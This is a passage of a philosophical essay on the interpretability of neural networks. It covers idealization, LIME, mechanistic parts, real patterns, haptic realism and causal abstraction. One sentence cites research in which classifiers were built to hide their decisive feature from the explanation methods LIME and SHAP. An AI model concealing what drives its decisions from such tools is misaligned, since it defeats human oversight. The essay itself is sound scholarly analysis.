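where *v* is the volume per mole (*V*/*n*) and *B* and *C* depend on the temperature and on how the molecules interact. At low pressure *v* is large, the later terms almost vanish, and the ideal gas law is left. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, takes this as a model of successful idealization: the law distorts only what makes no difference. Strevens's view of idealization is the same. By setting the attraction between molecules to zero, a physicist signals to informed readers that it can be ignored.

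Angela Potochnik defends a more permissive view in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). One of her examples, which Fleisher (2022) retells in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, is a biological model of food sharing among vampire bats. A vampire bat has to feed every night, and bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. In 1984 the biologist Gerald Wilkinson treated this sharing as a repeated game to explain how it could evolve. In a simple version, two bats can feed each other each time they meet. The giver loses *c*, the receiver gains *b*, and after each meeting they meet again with probability *w*. If both bats always give, each can expect a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A bat that takes but never gives gets *b* only once, because its partner then stops giving. Giving is better if the first total is larger, which simplifies to *wb* > *c*.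 For example, if the receiver gains three times what the giver loses, the bats need a better than one-in-three chance of meeting again.

The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually to get from these payoffs to the spread of a trait. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, so the model distorts factors that affect whether a trait spreads. In a small colony, chance can eliminate a useful trait, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Potochnik argues that biologists set these factors aside precisely because they make a difference and would otherwise hide the causal pattern of interest. On her view, which falsehoods are acceptable depends on which pattern the research is meant to reveal.

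One might object that the falsehoods are only a convenience, because all the understanding comes from a true claim that could replace them. For example, a biologist could say that *wb* > *c* favours generosity in so far as chance and the mixing of genes do not interfere. But scientists may have no practical way to find or state that claim without the false assumptions. A more serious worry is that an investigator could excuse any failed prediction by saying that it concerned some other pattern. An investigator who adopts Potochnik's view therefore needs independent evidence that the pattern exists and contributes to the behaviour in question.

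The rule "strike out any name that occurs twice" can be judged in the same way. For ordinary test sentences, it distorts little that affects the ranking. But if an added sentence mentions Mary again, both names occur twice, so the rule strikes out both and returns nothing. GPT-2 small still usually prefers "Mary". The rule fails there much as the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, but physicists can derive the limits of the gas law, while Wang and colleagues had to find this one by testing.

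### Idealization or deception?

Fleisher uses these ideas to defend *explainable AI* methods, many of which explain one AI system by building a second, simpler one. His main example is LIME. To explain why a bank's system refused a loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the system on each one, and fits a linear equation to the decisions, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The largest coefficients indicate which features mattered most. In one case LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

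Critics such as Cynthia Rudin (2019) and Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) regard such explanations as rationalizations. Fleisher reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the original system.
2. It also predicts the original system's decisions imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably gives no significant understanding.
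4. Therefore these explanations give no significant understanding.

He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law and the model of the bats also have both properties. He adds that LIME's distortions have the same benefits that lead scientists to idealize. They make the explanation simple enough to follow, mark some features as unimportant by setting them to zero, and direct attention to the small changes an applicant might make.

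This is a good reply to the claim that a false explanation must be worthless, but as Fleisher recognizes, it does not establish that LIME's explanations are good. A mistake can also make an explanation simpler, different methods often give conflicting answers about which features mattered, and successful uses "may (or may not) be relatively rare at the moment". Sullivan argues that Fleisher has shown what these methods are meant to do but not whether they do it. Physicists who set a quantity to zero usually have independent reasons to think it negligible, whereas LIME's zeros come from the approximation whose accuracy is in doubt.

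Fleisher's defence is also harder to extend to circuits. LIME is used to find which inputs affect a decision, and for that purpose it may not matter that the original system does not use a linear equation. But a circuit is meant to explain how the network computes its answer, so a false account of the computation is wrong about the thing it is meant to explain.

To tell idealization from deception, Sullivan asks what purpose the explanation serves, whether there is a justified practice of idealizing for that purpose, whether the explanation passes a test suited to the practice, and whether the people who receive it understand its limits. The purpose can reverse the verdict. Advice on how to get a loan next time may omit the applicant's age, which nobody can change, but if age was the main reason for the refusal, the same omission would be deceptive in an account of the decision. Sullivan's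 example of an idealization that went wrong is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. The 5 km limit saved computation but shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later removed it.

For the test, Sullivan works mainly with Strevens's view and considers two rules. Let *b* be the original system and *e* the explanation. The *map* rule requires that *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*. The *elimination* rule requires that removing any combination of the features the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the system's decision unchanged. Formally, if *X* is the full set of input features and *I* is the set treated as irrelevant, then *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every subset *Y* of *I*. Either rule can be relaxed to hold only with a stated probability.

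LIME and its main rival, SHAP, fail the map rule, since the best method in one comparison agreed with the original system only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knew of no direct test of elimination, but she thinks LIME and SHAP would not reliably pass one either. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that hid the feature that most determined their decisions from both methods.

These standards may be too strict. The ideal gas law does not match real gases exactly under any conditions, so it would also fail the map rule. Sullivan responds in part by allowing a method that fails as one kind of idealization to succeed as another, for instance as one of several models that each capture something different. That could make success too easy, so she requires anyone who claims a new kind of idealization to justify it. The elimination rule also depends on what "removing" a feature means,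 and applying it in full to just 20 supposedly irrelevant features would require testing over a million subsets.

Still, there is good reason to insist on every subset, as we can see by applying the rule to a network's components instead of its inputs. An investigator who ablated the later MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time might have declared them all irrelevant, and would have discovered the mistake only by ablating them together. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test was close to an elimination test for the heads outside their circuit. On average "Mary" stayed ahead, but with a smaller lead, so whether the circuit passes depends on whether we ask about the ranking or the size of the lead.

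Sullivan's last criterion, that readers should understand an explanation's limits, is easy to neglect. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between gas molecules, but physics students learn about that attraction, so nobody who uses the law seriously is misled. A reader who sees the label "backup name mover" in a diagram has no such training and will probably take it at face value.

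## Are the parts named in an explanation found in the system or imposed on it?

Strevens and Craver disagree about which details an explanation should keep, but both of their rules require a list of candidate parts. Wang and colleagues used attention heads as the parts because the engineers who designed the transformer had already divided it into heads. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, and nothing in the procedure makes each head do one recognizable job. A better division may already exist in the network, or researchers may have to create one.

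### Testing parts by changing them

Philosophers of mechanism explain a phenomenon by describing the parts of a system, what each part does and how their activities fit together. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test called *mutual manipulability* for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. As Baumgartner and Casini (2025) state it, the part must lie within the system, an ideal intervention on the part's activity must change the phenomenon, and an ideal intervention on the phenomenon must change the part's activity. For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs a person's recall of the way home, and asking the person to recall the route alters activity in the hippocampus. Stopping the heart would also end the recall, but starting to recall a route hardly affects the heart, so the heart is not part of the mechanism.

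The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small seem to pass this test. Replacing their output reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" as the next word, and moving the repeated name in the sentence changes their output. A unit that outputs the same number for every text would fail, even if later layers depended on that number.

Laura Franklin-Hall objected in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) that mechanists tell scientists to divide a system into the right parts without saying what makes a division right. Mutual manipulability is a test for candidate parts, but very odd ones can pass it. Suppose two heads contribute the numbers *a* and *b*, which both vary with the sentence, and the lead of "Mary" over "John" is *a* + 2*b*. We can define *p* = *a* + *b* and *q* = *b*, so that the lead is *p* + *q*. Anyone who can set *a* and *b* can change *p* while holding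 *q* fixed, which changes the lead. Changing the sentence generally changes *p* and *q* too. So *p* and *q* pass the test just as the heads do, although *p* is spread over both heads.

A mechanist could exclude *p* by requiring every part to have a particular location. That requirement is reasonable for muscles and neurons, but it would also exclude most features of neural networks. Researchers usually identify a feature with a direction in activation space, and the strength of a direction is a weighted sum of many activations, just as *p* is a sum of two contributions. If we drop the requirement and count *p* as a part, we must also count infinitely many other combinations of *a* and *b*. We can therefore use mutual manipulability to show that a proposed part is irrelevant, but not to choose between two divisions that both pass.

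### Patterns that shorten a description

Daniel Dennett suggested a different standard in *Real Patterns* (1991). A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data uses the pattern and is shorter than a list of every item, even if no one has thought of that description.

One of Dennett's illustrations is a set of pictures, each made of 900 dots, that show the same black and white bars under different amounts of noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Someone who has noticed the bars can instead describe them and list the exceptions. If noise has flipped a fraction *q* of the dots at random, information theory says that the list of exceptions takes about 900 × *H*(*q*) bits, where

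*H*(*q*) = −*q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* − (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*).

| Dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50% there is nothing to gain from mentioning the bars, so the picture no longer contains them as a pattern.

Several patterns can be real at once. Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe the bars, and 10% of the dots are exceptions. Describing the bars and the exceptions together takes 472 bits. A second observer finds a rule that takes 400 bits to state but is wrong about only 1% of the dots, for a total of 473. The observers disagree about which dots are noise, but both rules shorten the description by nearly half. Dennett accepted that, similarly, two ways of attributing beliefs to a person might predict the person's behaviour about equally well while disagreeing in some cases, and that there might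 be no deeper fact that made one of them correct.

This is a middle position, because the investigator chooses which pattern to use but cannot make the data contain it. Its weakness is that the length of a description depends on the language. In our example with two heads, *p* + *q* is a shorter formula than *a* + 2*b*, but only if we don't count the definitions of *p* and *q*. For a very large dataset, the choice between two general-purpose languages matters little, because translating one into the other adds only a fixed length to the description. But the choice can still determine which of two descriptions of nearly equal length is shorter.

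*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to neural networks. It measures an explanation's complexity separately from its faithfulness. An explanation is faithful in this framework only if its proposed parts and their meanings are consistent with the network's observed behaviour. Finding a good explanation is then a constrained optimization problem. This makes the investigator's choices explicit, but the investigator still has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a simpler explanation.

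Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), adopt Dennett's notion of a pattern. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), assigning these functions to places in the network (localization), and rebuilding the system from the resulting account (recomposition). Their main example is Chris Olah and colleagues' study of how InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, detects curves. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated particular units, and used these images to sort the units in the first five convolutional layers into families. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors towards the input. They concluded that simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines into early curves and then full curves.

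To check whether the units were detecting curves or particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves. The units responded regardless of colour or whether the shape was filled in. One member then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the account, and its responses to the same images were very similar to the original network's.

The circuit in InceptionV1 has more than 50,000 parameters, yet a few sentences describe its algorithm well enough for someone to rebuild it. This is good evidence of a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But the rebuilt network shows only that the algorithm can produce responses like the original's, and a different algorithm might produce them too. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes mainly from tracing its connections.

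Kästner and Crook also let the investigator's interests help determine which parts an explanation names. They want to identify a system's "epistemically relevant elements", which are robust patterns that underlie its behaviour and bear on what someone wants to know. A company and a regulator could therefore correctly list different elements of the same network.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists find mechanisms within mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple step in an account of a reflex, but it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Both levels are mechanistic, and which matters more depends on the research. Williams and colleagues apply this to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary of features divides one feature into several narrower ones. They argue that splitting is a failure to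 find the true features, as researchers often treat it, only if there is a single true set.

The comparison with biology gives the argument less support than it needs. Organs and cells are compatible divisions of one body, because each organ consists of cells, so someone who believes in natural parts can accept both. That belief is challenged only if two divisions *at the same level* cut across each other and work equally well, like *a* and *b* versus *p* and *q*. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for the finding that learned features do not provide a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and add that mechanisms described by such features are therefore underdetermined. That is closer to what the argument requires, though the features may not be unique because of a fault in the methods that produce them.

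### Knowledge by touch

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher who trained in visual neuroscience, gives the investigator a larger role. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she defends *haptic realism*, named after the sense of touch. Sight seems to show us an object without affecting it, but to feel a peach we have to handle it, and we handle it differently when checking whether it is ripe than when picking it. Chirimuuta thinks scientists learn about the brain in a similar way. They prepare it, simplify it and act on it for some purpose, and nobody can separate the brain's contribution to the resulting knowledge from the scientist's.

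Chirimuuta's main example is the "simple cell". Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to a bar of light at a particular place and angle, and called them simple. Later researchers described these cells as filters that multiply the brightness at each point by a weight, add up the results, and fire if the sum is high enough. This description works well for isolated bars and stripes shown to an anaesthetized animal, but less well for natural scenes, where a cell's response also depends on what surrounds its patch of the image. Chirimuuta considers the simple cell an *ideal pattern*. Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted* (2026), explains that such a pattern is a simplified analogy to brain processes, and that scientists construct it by interacting with brains in the laboratory. Chirimuuta thinks we should remain agnostic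 about whether the pattern represents anything in reality itself.

Later research on these cells lets us test the claim that the two contributions cannot be separated. Hubel and Wiesel had distinguished simple cells from complex cells, which respond to a bar of the right angle anywhere within a region. To classify a cell, researchers often show the animal drifting stripes and divide the size of the rhythmic part of the cell's firing by its average rate. These ratios tend to form two clusters, which suggests two kinds of cell. But Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach argued in 2002 that the ratio could produce two clusters from a single continuous population.

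Imagine that a cell's input is *c* + sin *t*, and that the cell fires in proportion to its input when the input is positive and otherwise not at all. If *c* is 1 or more, the input never drops below zero and the ratio is 1/*c*, so every cell with *c* above 2 has a ratio below 0.5. If *c* is 0, the ratio is π/2, or about 1.57, and it approaches 2 as *c* falls towards −1. Cells spread evenly over a wide range of *c* will therefore cluster at the two ends of the scale. In 2004, Nicholas Priebe and colleagues recorded voltages inside cells in cats and found two clusters in the cells' firing but none in their voltages.

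This supports Chirimuuta's suspicion of the categories, since a standard division of the visual cortex depended partly on a choice of measure. But it is also evidence against a strong reading of her claim about separability, because Priebe and colleagues identified one source of the clusters and measured the cells in a way that avoided it. Perhaps investigators can't remove all their contributions at once, but that doesn't mean they can't isolate a particular one. The clusters in the firing also aren't necessarily an illusion, because other neurons receive the firing and not the voltage.

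### Objections to haptic realism

Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, asks why simplification should have such large consequences. A tourist map leaves out nearly everything in a town, but the landmarks are still laid out much as it shows them, so why must cognition be "very different" from how an artificial network presents it? Chirimuuta replied that a map keeps the relationships that matter to its users, whereas artificial networks omit features of the brain that we know are important for cognition. For example, their units have no anatomy, and they leave out the brain's chemical signals. This is a good objection to using these networks as models of the brain, but it applies only to particular omissions and leaves open whether a better simplification could be literally true of what it includes.

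Figdor also questions Chirimuuta's claim that complexity is an "insurmountable" obstacle to a single general theory of how the brain produces cognition. Chirimuuta's answer assumes that explanation requires understanding. She thinks people cannot understand relationships in a space with more than about ten dimensions. Neuroscientists who study movement therefore compress recordings from many neurons to a few dimensions, but the activity relevant to a task probably has more, especially outside the laboratory. She concludes that we can have only partial theories. Figdor is not convinced that explanation requires understanding. Chirimuuta replies that by understanding she does not mean a subjective feeling, and that what counts as an explanation depends on scientists' goals and cognitive limits.

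Even if we accept the limit of ten dimensions, it only restricts what we can take in. A low-dimensional description of neural activity may be true of the brain even though it is partial and we chose it. Similarly, a shadow has fewer dimensions than the object that casts it, and we choose where to put the lamp, but the object and the lamp still determine the shadow's outline.

In the journal symposium that Haueis summarizes, the philosopher Zoe Drayson makes the related point that scientists may acquire knowledge by acting on the brain for practical purposes, but this concerns how they discovered something, not whether the result is true. Her objection counts against inferring mind-dependence directly from interaction. Chirimuuta can answer that purposes also affect the content of the result, because they determine which details a theory ignores. But once the content is fixed, it can be true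 or false independently of anyone's purposes, as with the circuit diagram.

Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues raise a problem that seems harder to me. Chirimuuta says that scientists interact with the brain, and interaction is causal. These causal relations either depend on the mind or they do not, so she cannot remain neutral about what exists. Haueis adds that saying brains literally have neurons is in tension with saying neurons are ideal patterns.

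Chirimuuta does hold that reality constrains investigators, and that only some sets of concepts will support the interventions they want to make. She could therefore accept that mind-independent causes exist and deny only that our categories match them. This view is consistent, but more modest than the claim that scientific representations convey no human-independent facts. If we know that cutting a nerve stops a movement because of something in the animal, we seem to know at least one such fact.

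### Explanations already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Explanatory View* is almost the opposite of Chirimuuta's view. They call the computations a trained network performs over its learned representations its *ur-explanation*, and think the researcher's task is to uncover it. Separate support is needed for the view's claims about what the network contains, what it means for an explanation to match it, and whether people could understand that explanation.

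Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism to argue that a neural network contains an explanation. According to the original argument, the success of our best theories would be miraculous if they were not approximately true. Neural networks also predict new cases accurately, and this too would be a miracle if their representations did not roughly correspond to things in the world. The argument gives some reason to think that a successful network has learned real regularities. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the explanation it contains, its "ur-explanation", is unique. That does not follow, because two quite different accounts of a process can both be approximately true.

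Chirimuuta rejects the original argument as question-begging, because a well-chosen simplification could also succeed in practice. Her objection has some force against a second use of the argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that a researcher's explanation is faithful if it predicts activations at every layer and the representations pass causal tests. The strength of this inference depends on how demanding the tests are, and they concede in a footnote that current statistical tests may be far too weak to support it.

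Ayonrinde and Jaburi use *explanatory faithfulness* to mean how closely an explanation matches the network's own activations, layer by layer. This is well defined once someone has chosen a way to measure the match. But a complete record of the network's calculation matches perfectly and explains almost nothing, so they say that a good explanation must also be compact and illuminating. They accept that the appropriate level of precision, and even the way of measuring it, depends on what the interpreter wants.

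The other consequence is that matching activations does not determine what the parts are. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, −1). We can describe this as 3 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1), which treats each unit as a part. We can also describe it as 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1), which uses two directions that each involve both units. Both descriptions give the same activations, so they are equally faithful by this definition. If the parts matter, we need another reason to prefer one description.

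Under the strong version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence whose implicit knowledge falls within some class of explanatory complexity. Under the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true or defining the class of complexity. They add that a convincing case against even the weak version should lead researchers to reconsider the field's direction.

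Kästner and Crook are optimistic because biologists have repeatedly invented concepts for unfamiliar systems, so they see little reason to expect structure in trained networks that people are fundamentally unable to grasp. This is encouraging, but curve detectors are an easy case, since we already had the concept of a curve. Chirimuuta's limit of ten dimensions doesn't settle the question either, because people can follow a proof too long to hold in mind by checking it one step at a time, and they might understand a complicated network in the same way. The optimism therefore depends on whether the network divides into parts that make sense separately. Weak optimism may also be little comfort to a safety auditor if the rare, dangerous behaviour comes from the portion of the network that nobody understands.

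### Does complete access settle the matter?

Kästner and Crook give three reasons to expect more success with artificial networks than with brains. We know a network's architecture, training data and weights. We can run any experiment on it with complete precision and observe all the effects. We can also build networks that are easier to study.

The first two reasons undermine much of Chirimuuta's argument when we apply it to networks. Brains change with experience, no two neurons are alike, and recording from a cell can disturb it. By contrast, a researcher can ablate a head in GPT-2 small, restore it, and repeat the experiment next year on identical weights. Part of her argument still applies, because the network is too complicated to understand without simplifying it, and how we simplify it depends partly on our purposes. The third reason is different, because redesigning a network to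 suit our methods makes it easier to understand by changing the thing we set out to explain.

Complete access to a system also doesn't tell us which parts to look for. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this with a simulated microprocessor in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They ran three video games on it, including Donkey Kong, and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong but not the other two games. A neuroscientist might have called these the Donkey Kong transistors, but Jonas and Kording warned that this would be badly misleading, because a transistor performs a basic operation that isn't specific to any game. We can recognize the mistake because engineers designed the chip and we have their account of its parts, whereas nobody has a comparable account of what training produced in GPT-2 small.

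The network's arithmetic provides some evidence, though. In an MLP, the non-linear function acts on each unit separately. If it replaces negative numbers with zero, it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Applying the same rule to the coefficients in the other description, 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1), gives the wrong result, because both are positive and nothing changes. So we have an objective reason to treat the units as parts at this step, because the rule is much simpler to state for units than for the other directions.

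A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token, and every layer adds to it. The individual numbers in this list have no special status, because an engineer could rotate the axes of the whole space, adjust the weights to compensate, and get a network with the same outputs. MLP units do have a special status, but many of them are polysemantic, and we can know that a unit is a natural part of the arithmetic without knowing what it contributes to the choice of "Mary".

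## When does a simple algorithm count as what a network computes?

At least two algorithms give the right answers to Wang and colleagues' test sentences. The first strikes out the repeated name and outputs the one that remains. The second notes whether the repeated name came first or second when the sentence introduced the two people, and outputs the name from the other position. Someone who sees only the network's answers cannot tell which algorithm it uses, if either. To claim that it uses one of them, researchers need a relation between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations, and that relation must be one that could fail to hold. Many researchers use causal abstraction for this.

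### Matching under intervention

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the network and the algorithm alike as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. To run the model is to apply the rules in order, from the inputs to the outputs. An intervention overrides some of the rules, usually by holding a variable at a chosen value. Let *L* be the network (the low-level model) and *H* the algorithm (the high-level model). Then *H* is a causal abstraction of *L* when

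τ(Run(*L<sub>i</sub>*)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

for every intervention *i* in some specified set. The symbols mean the following:

- *L<sub>i</sub>* is the network with the intervention *i* in place.
- Run(*L<sub>i</sub>*) is the list of values that all its variables then take.
- τ (tau) translates such a list into values of the algorithm's variables.
- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm, so *H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub> is the algorithm with the corresponding change.

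The equation holds when two procedures give the same result. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate what happens, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. If *i* changes nothing, the equation requires only that the network and the algorithm match on ordinary runs. We use the other interventions to rule out algorithms that reach the right answers by different steps.

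### Three gates and a small network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. A simple algorithm for this uses three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. With inputs *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>4</sub>, each 0 or 1, the algorithm is

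*B*<sub>1</sub> = XNOR(*A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>), *B*<sub>2</sub> = XNOR(*A*<sub>3</sub>, *A*<sub>4</sub>), *C* = XNOR(*B*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>).

The network has no gates. It multiplies, adds, and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its first layer computes

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>), *h*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub>), *h*<sub>4</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>).

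Its second layer computes

*k*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub> − *h*<sub>4</sub>), *k*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*h*<sub>3</sub> + *h*<sub>4</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>), *k*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>), *k*<sub>4</sub> = ReLU(*h*<sub>3</sub> + *h*<sub>4</sub>),

and its output is *y* = ReLU(*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub> − 0.99*k*<sub>3</sub> − 0.99*k*<sub>4</sub>).

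We translate from the network to the algorithm by letting each *x* stand for the corresponding *A*. We set *B*<sub>1</sub> to 1 if *h*<sub>1</sub> = *h*<sub>2</sub> and to 0 otherwise, and do the same for *B*<sub>2</sub> with *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>. We set *C* to 1 if *y* is 0, and to 0 if *y* is positive. The units *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k*<sub>4</sub> correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

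For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the two values in each pair differ, so *C* should be 1. The first layer gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second gives (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, so *y* is 0 and *C* is 1.

An *interchange intervention* tests whether the network computes its output in the way the algorithm does. We run the network on one input, the source, and take the activations that supposedly carry some variable. We then patch them into a run on another input, the base. Making the same exchange in the algorithm gives a prediction, which we compare with the patched network's output. The table shows an exchange of *B*<sub>1</sub>.

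| Run | *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub> | *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k*<sub>4</sub> | *y* | *C* from the network | *B*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub> and *C* in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Source (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Base with *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> from the source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

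The base and the source both give the answer 1, but the algorithm predicts 0 for the mixture, and the network's output matches. The weight is −0.99 because with −1, *y* in the last row would have been exactly 0 and the answer wrong.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. There are 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, and for *B*<sub>1</sub> the network passes all 256 tests. If we had claimed instead that *h*<sub>1</sub> alone carries *B*<sub>1</sub>, the network would pass only 176 of the 256 tests, or 69%. One of the failed tests uses the base (1, 0, 1, 0) again, with the source (0, 1, 1, 0). The first pair is unequal in both the base and the source, so the exchange should not change the output. But *h*<sub>1</sub> drops from 1 to 0, the rest of the network computes as if the first pair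 were equal, and the output changes. A false claim can therefore fail the test when we have to say in advance which units carry a variable.

Trained networks seldom score 100%, and it is not obvious how to describe the remaining cases. Suppose a network follows the three-gate algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. Strictly speaking, it implements a different algorithm that includes this exception. We would normally say that the network misjudges that pair, but this assumes the original algorithm is the standard. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be reasonable when the original algorithm is simpler, or when the larger system around the network treats the answer as an error and corrects it. The three-gate algorithm is then an idealization of the network, and anyone who uses it needs a reason to prefer it to the more accurate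 algorithm.

### Two correct divisions of one system

Another circuit in the same paper, which we can call the shortcut circuit, solves the task with different intermediate variables. Its variable *D*<sub>1</sub> records whether the first pair is equal, just as *B*<sub>1</sub> does. Its variable *D*<sub>2</sub> computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output *C* copies *D*<sub>2</sub>. Nothing in the circuit records whether the second pair is equal.

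We can nevertheless translate it exactly into the three-gate circuit by setting *B*<sub>1</sub> = *D*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> = XNOR(*D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub>). For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), *D*<sub>1</sub> is 0 because the first pair differs, and *D*<sub>2</sub> is 0 because the two relations differ. So *B*<sub>2</sub> is XNOR(0, 0) = 1, which is right because the second pair is equal. We can also translate back, using *D*<sub>2</sub> = XNOR(*B*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>), so no information is lost. Both descriptions are correct about every state of the system.

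The two divisions differ in which interventions are simple. In the three-gate circuit, we set *B*<sub>1</sub> to 0 by holding one variable fixed. To get the same effect in the shortcut circuit, we have to hold *D*<sub>1</sub> at 0 and also replace the rule for *D*<sub>2</sub> with one that outputs 1 exactly when *A*<sub>3</sub> and *A*<sub>4</sub> differ. Holding *D*<sub>1</sub> at 0 alone would not affect the answer, because nothing in the shortcut circuit depends on *D*<sub>1</sub>. An experimenter who can only overwrite values will therefore conclude that *D*<sub>1</sub> is idle, while one who can also rewrite rules can make the shortcut circuit respond exactly as the three-gate circuit does.

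Unlike the small ReLU network, trained networks generally do not keep each variable in its own group of units, which makes it hard to insist on the simpler kind of intervention. In 2024 a team led by Geiger trained networks on the same-or-different task and found no groups of units that matched *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>. They got a match only after rotating a layer's activation space and using the new axes in place of the units. To find the rotation, they used *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts the alignment map until interchange interventions on the network give the outputs the algorithm predicts.

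Geiger and colleagues therefore propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a simple kind of abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. In this kind of abstraction, each of the algorithm's variables has its own separate group of translated variables. They do not specify which translations are permitted, and which algorithms a network counts as implementing depends heavily on that choice.

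### Rocks, walls and word processors

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to trained networks. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed list of states according to a rule. Suppose an automaton passes through the states *P*, *Q*, *P*, *Q*. Over four seconds, a rock warming in the sun also passes through four slightly different states, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>4</sub>. If we define *P* as "*r*<sub>1</sub> or *r*<sub>3</sub>" and *Q* as "*r*<sub>2</sub> or *r*<sub>4</sub>", the rock passes through *P*, *Q*, *P*, *Q*. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the structure of the word processor WordStar. If these arguments work, knowing which program a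 brain or a network runs tells us nothing about it. Newman's objection raises the same problem for claims about structure.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the rock matches the automaton only in what actually happened. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states. But almost any object with a clock and a dial attached could meet this requirement for an automaton without inputs, so Chalmers added that a computation's states must have parts. Each state is a list of values, a separate part of the physical system must realize each value, and the causal relations among those parts must mirror the rules of the computation.

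This is a good reply to Putnam's rock. Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's demands, since the equation must hold under interventions and the interventions can target one variable at a time. But Chalmers's reply assumes we cannot choose the parts as freely as Putnam chose the states.

### A map that contains the answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this assumption is essential. If the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The theorem concerns interventions built from activations that inputs can produce, as in an interchange intervention, and it has five assumptions:

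1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
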